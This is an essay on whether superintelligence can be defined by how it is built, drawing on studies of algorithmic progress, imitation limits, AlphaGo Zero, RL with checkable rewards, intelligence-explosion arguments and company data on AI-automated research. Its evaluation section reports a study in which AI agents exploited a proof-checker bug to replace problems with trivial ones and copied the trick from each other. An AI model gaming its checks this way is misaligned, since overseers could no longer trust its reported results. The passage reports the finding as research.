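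The two contributions that the equation treats as separate may depend on each other. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to find out where the savings in computing power had come from. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The gain from a better algorithm can therefore be much larger for someone with more computing power.

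Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their experiments to the computing power of 2023 and could account for a roughly 3,360-fold saving in computation compared with the LSTM. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, which better balances a model's size with the amount of its training data, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues describe most gains as coming from many small improvements, not a few breakthroughs. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against that view for language models up to 2023, but the models were tiny and the largest savings are extrapolations.

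In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that some algorithms help only at large scale, which makes rapid progress through software alone less likely. He expects the effect to be small because he thinks companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little between measurements.

More recent evidence suggests that algorithms account for a large share of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, said that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of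 those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the finding that new algorithms and large computers make each other more valuable.

None of these figures shows progress slowing as models approached human level. Ho and colleagues' scale doesn't mark human level, so it can't show when a model passed that point. But the AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, one of several recent results that Genewein and colleagues list, shows that current methods have surpassed what the best mathematicians had achieved on at least some problems. A human-level ceiling on every ability is therefore no longer plausible, but a ceiling on some abilities is still possible and could keep a system from being far above people at nearly everything.

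Human researchers devised the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, and other people can learn both from published papers. It is less clear whether humans or AI deserve the credit for the latest gains. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a figure taken from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. One explanation is that AI now does much of the research. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggested that the acceleration might instead be the delayed effect of a human invention, the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models, and AI agents were then too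 weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and was about the same size.

Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. If nostalgebraist is right, even the fastest recent progress came from a method that people devised and understood well enough to use at two companies.

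## Whether learning from humans stops at human level

The teacher version of the construction account classifies a system by what it learned from. Under this version, a system is a superintelligence if it has abilities that no system could gain from human examples and human judgement. It therefore doesn't matter that people invented the reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist credits for the recent acceleration. The line between AGI and superintelligence falls near human level only if learning from humans can't take a system much past that level.

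### The case for a ceiling

Silver and Sutton argue that imitation can reproduce much of what people can do, but that new theorems and technologies go beyond what people currently understand, so existing human data can't contain them. They conclude that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects.

Human judges have a related limit because they score an idea by what they expect to happen. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement". If the best experiment looks foolish to experts, training on their scores makes a model less likely to propose it.

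Silver and Sutton argue that an AI trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Each explanation would have matched what experts of the time believed. People moved past each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world and learning from the results, and Silver and Sutton think AI must do the same.

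People can be the source of those results. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was good is reporting a result, while a chef who scores the recipe on paper is prejudging it. "Human judgement" in the teacher version could cover both. If it includes the eater's report, a system could learn from human judgement to bake better than any chef, so it would not be limited to human level. The teacher version is therefore more plausible if "human judgement" means only prejudgement.

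Even prejudgement can take a learner beyond what its judges can do. Many people can tell a good speech from a dull one but can't write a good one. A model could write sixteen speeches, learn from the judges' favourite, write sixteen better ones, and continue until the judges could no longer tell which was best. The limit would be the quality people can recognise, which may be well above the quality they can produce.

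### Records that contain more than their authors knew

An AI that learns by imitating humans could also surpass them. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's data to discover that the planets move in ellipses.

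An AI trained only to predict texts written up to 1601, including Brahe's journal, would have to predict each position of Mars he recorded. Its penalty would fall as its predictions improved, including for the nights when Mars appears to move backwards. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the network that captured how planets move, even though Brahe couldn't explain it.

The example works because the journal is a record of the sky as well as of Brahe's work. Human text contains many other records of this kind, such as harvest yields, medical charts and share prices. It also contains facts that nobody has yet connected. A learner can in principle find patterns there that no person has noticed.

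However, a network can predict well without finding the underlying law. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newton's mechanics. It claims only that a system trained to predict people could in theory surpass them.

A defender of the teacher version could reply that Brahe's numbers are feedback from the world that a human wrote down, not human examples. But much ordinary training text also records the world in this way, so by the same reasoning today's language models already learn from something other than people.

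### Three advisers

A model can also surpass each of its human sources by pooling what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three ways this can happen. The model can average out individuals' mistakes, take each answer from the people who know the subject, or combine facts known to different people into an answer that none of them had.

Averaging out mistakes works like taking a vote. Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

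- All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%.
- Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%.
- The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

If the three advisers all learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than one adviser. Voting can even lower accuracy when a question is so misleading that each independent adviser is right only 40% of the time, because the majority is then right about 35% of the time.

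Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in chess. They trained models to continue game records from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated up to a chosen limit. The training data included the moves and results but not the rules or the players' ratings. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500, as did models trained on players rated up to 1300.

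The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model turns its predictions into choices. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move, including blunders, as often as it predicts the players would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move, so if half the players would find the good move and the rest would make various mistakes, the model plays the good move nearly every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that imitates its sources perfectly can't outperform the best of them at a temperature of 1.

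A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not rise above that rating. The researchers attribute this to its less varied training games, which left fewer scattered mistakes to cancel out. They also warn that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

Abreu and colleagues tested the effect on invented facts that their model could not have seen before. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On average, 20 experts agreed on the right answer to a question, while the wrong answers were scattered. The researchers point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a model may also need to learn from people who write mostly about what they know.

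Whether pooling can produce superintelligence depends on the threshold. Morris and colleagues require a system to outperform every individual at most cognitive tasks, and pooling could bring a model much closer to that. Genewein and colleagues compare the system with tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Pooling helps much less with this threshold, because the experts can pool their knowledge too.

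### Go without human games

The classic evidence that programs can learn without human teachers comes from Go. AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then from playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began by playing random moves.

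For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network suggested moves, and a search program explored where they might lead. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. In three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

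AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of human data. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its first 24 hours of training.

Yet a program that started from human games could still go far beyond any human player if it also learned in other ways. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human data, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11, so avoiding human data may have helped.

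Searching during play also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The larger version scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A system can therefore perform far above the level of its first guesses by spending longer on a problem, if it can tell good outcomes from bad ones. In Go, a computer can always tell who won a finished game.

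### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies a similar idea to language models, which try mathematics and programming problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models are first trained on a vast amount of human text. Researchers disagree about whether the reinforcement learning gives the models new abilities or mainly helps them use existing ones more reliably.

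One test is to let a model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training raises the model's score with one try but not with 256, the training has probably made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this might happen. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each right answer earns 1 and each wrong answer 0. The method then compares each attempt with the group:

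advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. But if all eight fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The formula adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the problem, even though problems like this are the ones it most needs to learn to solve.

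Cai and colleagues tested five models on competition and textbook-style mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the models' average score with 256 tries by 0.5 percentage points. The team then ran three rounds of training in which they showed each model a teacher's worked solutions to 10 problems it could barely solve and 10 it had failed in 256 tries, then returned to reinforcement learning. This average rose to 9.8 points above that of the original models. The result supports a modest form of the teacher version, in which a learner that never succeeds by itself needs help from someone who can.

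In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what such training changes inside an answer. They tested a small model on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a single try from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing only about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

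The original model could therefore write nearly all of a better solution by itself. The other 4% still matters, just as a chess player might improve greatly by changing only a few moves in each game. When the researchers used the original model's most likely tokens at the points of disagreement, its success rate reached only 14.7%.

Neither experiment tests whether learning stops at human level, because people had already solved all the problems. Both examine a different limit, the range of problems the original model can solve, and even that is hard to measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. The limit also depends on how many attempts a developer can run. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight tries will contain a success less than 1% of the time, but a million tries will give about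 1,000 successes to learn from.

Problems that nobody had solved are a better test. One example is the AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which Genewein and colleagues list among recent achievements. No human had written the proof, so the system could not have copied it. But the system had learned from much human mathematics, and outsiders can't tell how much of its success came from checkable rewards, pooled knowledge or long searches.

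Checks also differ in how much they cover. The proof checker Lean examines every step of an argument, while a program that compares final answers doesn't check how the model reached them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a second model can work out the intended answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the written reasoning leads clearly to them or plays an important part in producing them.

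### Data better than people can supply

Learning from people could also stop if developers run out of good human data, an obstacle Genewein and colleagues call the data wall. Models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on. Simply training each model on the previous model's output can stall progress or make the models worse.

Developers can let a model work on a problem for a long time, keep only its best results, and train the next model to produce them quickly. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by learning from its own searches. Developers can also produce data from simulations or from agents that act and observe the results. Genewein and colleagues think that with such methods, the data wall might delay progress without stopping it.

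Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers data quality as well as quantity. It defines a "human-quality ceiling" as roughly the best data that developers can easily get from experts or things people have built. Companies have been moving towards this ceiling. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models that an AI can learn from.

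Above the ceiling, developers have no better expert to copy. Forethought argues that AI can still make better data, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already create training tasks that lead to data above the ceiling. AI could also think for a long time to produce better demonstrations than any in its training data. Because making such data is harder than collecting it from people, Forethought expects progress to slow above the ceiling but not stop. It adds that data in many areas is already near the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

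This argument is strongest where answers are easy to check. A model that thinks longer about a mathematics problem can discard the attempts that fail. Predictions about whether a new company will succeed are harder to check, so a model that thinks longer about one may only find more arguments for a wrong first answer.

### Concepts that nobody has taught

A system might have plenty of good data and still be unable to think beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learned ideas such as force and causality from people who had already formed them. They may be very good at combining such ideas but unable to discover new ones from raw observations.

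To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think this model is very unlikely to be able to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, the law of gravitation and the concept of electromagnetism. Hassabis's Einstein Test is similar but gives the system everything people knew in 1911.

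If a model limited to pre-Newton knowledge failed, that wouldn't prove that AI can't form concepts. The model would lack later measurements of light and of Mercury's orbit, so it would be missing evidence as well as ideas. The Brahe example is easier in this respect, because his journal contained the evidence Kepler needed.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a network can discover some concepts without a human teacher. It rediscovered standard sequences of corner moves that professionals use, and later preferred variations that people had not known. But it did so in a small world with exact rules, where it could play millions of games. Genewein and colleagues suggest that new concepts about nature would have to pass physical tests, and faster computers can't speed up every chemical reaction or the development of every living organism. They also note that the barrier might keep individual systems near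 human level while large groups of them still went far beyond that level.

### Keeping the tests ahead of the learner

Learning from results works only if someone can measure them correctly. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. As systems improve, they reach the maximum scores on existing tests, and beyond human level, developers can no longer rely on comparing them with human answers. Nobody knows how to build a practical test of general superhuman intelligence, as opposed to skill at a collection of separate tasks.

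Strong learners also find faults in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. So even in mathematics, a learner can be rewarded for exploiting a mistake in the checking program instead of for finding a real proof.

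AI can help people write new tests and look for cheating, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open problem to make such tests both general and safe. If the tests stop improving, learning may stall or go in the wrong direction. The level of ability at which this happens depends on the quality of the tests, so it need not be human level.

### Persuasion and research judgement

Many valuable tasks have no automatic check. Reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly on tasks with objective answers that a program can confirm, a limit that *SARL* (2026) describes as a "bottleneck of verifiability".

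Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs, the internet also contains few records of how people did the work. It has plenty of advice about how to negotiate, for instance, but few records of each step that successful negotiators took. Reed compares learning from such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. He concludes that AI will have to learn most other tasks by doing them in the real world. He supports this with examples and analogies, not with an experiment comparing ways of training.

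Persuasion can be measured by whether listeners change their minds. A model that learned from their reactions could discover arguments that every professional speechwriter would have rejected, but it would need many real listeners. At the usual statistical standards, it takes about 30,000 listeners per message to distinguish one that convinces 5% of people from one that convinces 5.5%. AlphaGo Zero could play 30,000 games in less than half an hour. Simulated listeners would be faster, but a model that learned only from them could become good at persuading the simulation instead of people.

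Research judgement is harder still, because a decision about which question to study may take years to prove right or wrong, while a model can quickly learn whether a program runs. A laboratory also rarely learns what would have come of the projects it rejected. Forethought notes that developers have abundant data on coding but much less that demonstrates good "research taste". Some research decisions get quick feedback, as when a change to a training procedure lowers a small model's error, but the lower error doesn't show whether the change was the most important one to try.

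Forethought is more optimistic than Reed because learning algorithms often work in new areas even when trained networks don't. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can train a network to play either game. AI researchers might therefore develop an algorithm on tasks that can be checked automatically, then use it to learn other work from as few examples as a person needs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience.

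Those recordings would still be human examples. A system could learn from them to be competent and to combine the skills of 1,000 people, but the recordings alone wouldn't show it a strategy that none of those people had tried. The system would need to experiment and see what happened to find one.

### A different limit in each domain

The evidence doesn't support a single limit at human level. How capable a system can become by learning from humans depends on what people have recorded, what they can recognise and what they can test.

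| Domain | Available feedback | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | Exact, automatic and almost free | Systems went far beyond people, with or without human games to start from. |
| Formal mathematics | Automatic checks of every step | Systems have proved results that no person had, though they also learned from human mathematics. |
| Programming | Automatic tests that may miss faults | Learning can pass human level where the tests capture what users need. |
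| Experimental science | Physical results, often slow | Learning beyond human knowledge is possible in principle, at the speed of the experiments. |
| Persuasion | Reactions of real people | A human-level ceiling is plausible for imitation, but nothing shows that learning from reactions would stop there. |
| Research judgement | Late and incomplete results | Human examples may matter most here, and the case for a lasting ceiling is strongest. |

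The teacher version is right that copying answers and pleasing judges can leave a system unable to find what people have missed. It works much less well as a definition of superintelligence, because a general system could have abilities in mathematics that no human example could teach while its research judgement remained no better than that of the people it copied. A defender of the definition would have to say how many such abilities make the whole system a superintelligence. Jagged ability causes the same problem for the level account.

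The definition is also hard to apply to a single ability. The AI's Navier–Stokes proof went beyond what people had achieved. But to show that no system could have learned to find it from human text alone, researchers would have to rule out every way of combining and searching through what people had already written.

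## When AI systems do the building

The builder version of the construction account defines superintelligence as what only more-than-human researchers could produce. To apply this definition, someone has to know what human researchers could never have produced, and knowing what they haven't produced yet isn't enough. The difficulty is similar to that of showing that no system could have learned to find the Navier–Stokes proof from human text.

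### Good's argument

I. J. Good gave the best-known reason to expect machines to take over from human designers. In the 1965 passage that Chalmers quotes, he argues that his ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines and so would start an intelligence explosion, making the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine purely by its level of ability, but his conclusion is about who builds the next machine. The conclusion depends on his definition covering all intellectual activities, including the design of machines. His argument is therefore less secure for a system with uneven ability. A machine might far surpass people at law, medicine and physics but be no better than they are at AI research, and so have no special advantage in designing a successor. A machine that surpassed people only at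 AI research could start the process without being ultraintelligent.

Chalmers restates the argument in a form closer to the builder version. Suppose people design the most intelligent machine they can, and it is more intelligent than they are. If greater intelligence makes a better designer, this machine can design one more intelligent than itself. People could not have designed that successor, because they had already reached their limit.

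The conclusion follows only if the first machine is the best that people could ever design, not just the best they have designed so far. If a company's new model designs a better one next year, human researchers might have reached the same design in ten years. People's intelligence must also be what limits their designs. If they stopped where they did because they ran out of chips, a more intelligent designer with the same chips might do little better.

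Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers and then run on the faster computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, their speed would become infinite after four years if the laws of physics didn't limit it.

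A speed explosion would change the world, but it would do little to support distinguishing AGI from superintelligence by how they can be built. This is because AI designers that thought exactly like people, only faster, would build nothing that people couldn't build with more time.

### How much each generation gains

Chalmers calls the step from AI+ (more intelligent than any human) to superintelligence the amplification premise. His extension argument, which concerns methods people can improve, goes only as far as AI+.

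1. The first AI+ is more intelligent than whoever created it.
2. Each machine in the series will create one more intelligent than itself, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it.
3. If the series continues, it will eventually reach superintelligence.

The argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent is also a 10% better designer, it can design another machine that is 10% more intelligent than itself. Without this assumption, every machine could still create a more intelligent one, but the gains might shrink so quickly that no machine ever becomes much more intelligent than the first.

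Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 and its successor is 10% better. If every later generation also gains 10%, ability after 20 generations is 1.1^20, or about 6.7. If the gain halves each time instead, ability is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.21. In an intermediate case, each generation's gain is 10% divided by its generation number, so the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on.

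| Gain in each generation | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | No limit, but doubling takes about 620 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Levels off at about 1.21 |

Each machine in the bottom row is more intelligent than its maker, as in Good's argument, but no explosion follows. The middle row has no upper limit, yet anyone watching would probably call it a plateau. With steady gains of 10%, ability reaches ten times its original level within 25 generations. On the ratio scale used earlier, the most intelligent human scores ten times as much as a mouse, so this increase would satisfy Chalmers's mouse comparison if the series starts just above that human.

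Chalmers acknowledges that returns might diminish, but suspects that they would grow. He points out that small differences in ability among people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The example suggests that design ability can rise steeply with intelligence, but Turing also had the right training and worked at the right time, when others were studying the same problem. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent of Turing's most famous result in the same year.

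Nobody knows which row describes AI research, and different parts of it might follow different rows. Finding faster ways to multiply matrices, for example, must eventually bring diminishing returns, because the time a method takes can't fall below zero. Researchers can keep ability growing by moving from one kind of improvement to another, as long as there are other kinds left to try.

Chalmers also considers a version of the argument that doesn't assume a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at designing AI, and other abilities that tend to improve with it. This version can accommodate jagged ability, but it leaves open whether the other abilities do improve. A series of machines might get better and better at designing AI while remaining mediocre at diplomacy. The later machines could then be far beyond what people could build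 without being far better than people at nearly everything.

The two accounts also classify the machines in the halving series differently. If people can design the first machine but none of its successors, the builder version counts every successor as a superintelligence, even though the whole series stays within 21% of a machine that people made, while the level account, with a threshold like Chalmers's, counts none of them.

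### How AI systems can improve AI

The word "generation" covers several different processes. An AI system can look for better designs, such as a new kind of network or a training procedure that uses fewer chips. If the system halves the cost of training a model, the company can train two models or one larger model for the same money, and use the results to look for further savings.

AI systems can also make better training data, which improves the next model even if the network's design doesn't change. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly already happening through models that reason at length.

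Dividing work among copies of a model is another source of improvement. A company can assign one copy to write code, another to look for bugs and a hundred more to try variations of an experiment. Each gain in efficiency lets the company run more copies on the same chips. In a footnote, Chalmers also credits Solomonoff with this idea of a "population explosion" of artificial researchers.

None of these processes requires a designer more able than a person. Human-level systems could start all of them, and people already do each one more slowly. This makes it hard to tell where the builder version's line falls.

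If improvements feed back strongly enough, growth can be faster than exponential. Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows continuously at 10% a year. After nine years it is about 2.5. Now suppose the growth rate is proportional to ability, so that a system twice as able improves at 20% a year. Ability then grows hyperbolically, following the formula 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), where *t* is the number of years. It is 2 after five years, 10 after nine, 100 after about nine years and eleven months, and infinite after ten.

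Genewein and colleagues regard sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption. In finite systems, something usually slows growth long before the formula reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. They don't know where the curve would bend for AI research, because its automation has only just begun. Growth in the early years would look much the same whether the curve bent at twice human ability or a thousand times.

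### What could slow the process

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and analysing results and 20 spent waiting for training runs. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 20 days.

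OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. As AI takes over more tasks, those hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and hold back progress. Computing power is another limit, and the company thinks it may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026, each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since records began in January 2025. But the company also had much more computing power by then, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the AI agents.

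A better researcher can learn more from each experiment by choosing it well. But the full value of some improvements is visible only in large training runs, as the comparison between transformers and LSTMs suggests, so even an excellent researcher may have to wait for an expensive test. This limit would apply to superhuman researchers too, and could keep them from getting very far ahead of human ones.

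Evaluation can also slow research, because a company has to find out which of its agents' many ideas are good. For example, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Mathematics has unusually good methods of checking, but a mistaken idea about how to train a model may come to light only after weeks of training. A company that builds its next ideas on that mistake will lose more time.

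None of these obstacles has clearly stopped progress so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, a year is less time than the 25 generations in the example above would take, unless generations become very short.

### How much of the research AI does now

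The best public figures come from the companies themselves. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

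The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running and serving models. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

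A success rate of 46% leaves people a lot to do. If a project requires five such tasks in a row, and successes are independent, an agent completes all five unaided about 2% of the time. In practice, the agent can retry a task, or a person can correct it. OpenAI reported in September that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months.

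People also still make most of the choices. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Agents were particularly good at fixing problems with research equipment and software. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with faulty experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Interviews with OpenAI's researchers give some evidence about where the important ideas come from. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers credited humans with the ideas sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. They still complained about the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

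Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by the time a person would need to do them. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates because it uses a different measure.

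METR tried to measure the effect on progress instead of counting tasks. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica, the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began could still be right.

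If these estimates are right, AI accounts for 80% of an extra 0.9, so its help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, ten years of research takes just under six. This is a large effect, but only on how soon results arrive. Evidence for the builder version would have to come from the content of the work, and the report about Codex and pretraining comes closest. But without the agent, people could easily have had the insight it "helped to generate" a few months later.

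### Forecasts of automated researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take over the rest of the research soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, all of the forecasters think the first "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It will have arrived roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

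Their forecasts have changed quickly. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported little change in their expectations. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected automated researchers soonest, then gave them a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's assessment was the main reason for the revision, so any error in it would carry over to the new dates. The forecasters warn that their modelling may contain mistakes, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

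Their record gives some reason for caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. But by November they judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

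A survey in OpenAI's November report asked 101 people how much they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, so 60% of the team with agents seemed about as useful to them as the whole team without agents. The forecasters' milestone corresponds roughly to an answer of 100%, which gives an idea of how far there is to go. However, the survey was hypothetical, and losing colleagues for three months is very different from replacing them permanently.

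Even if the milestone arrives on schedule, it won't show whether AI has gone beyond what people can build. The milestone compares AI working alone with people working alone, and a company might prefer the AI because it is faster or cheaper. Vitalik Buterin's stricter test requires that people no longer add anything to what the AI produces, and the builder version is stricter than his.

### Sooner or only

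An experiment could in principle tell the two apart. Suppose an AI system discovers a much better training method and its company keeps the method secret. The company then gives 100 human teams the same background knowledge and computers, but no AI assistance, and asks each to find something as good within a year. If one team succeeds, the method was within human reach.

If all 100 teams fail within a year, humans may still be able to succeed with a few more years of work. When each team has a 3% chance of success in a year, all 100 will fail about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard the experiment can't rule out a chance of about 3%. At that rate, at least one of the 100 teams would almost certainly succeed within ten years.

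The pattern of failure would be more informative. If larger teams get closer than smaller ones, and all of them get closer each year, the AI system probably just got there sooner than people would have. If teams of every size get stuck at the same point for years, they may have reached a real limit. An explanation for the limit would strengthen the case. For example, a design might depend on thousands of choices that affect one another, so that nobody could divide them among specialists or keep track of them all.

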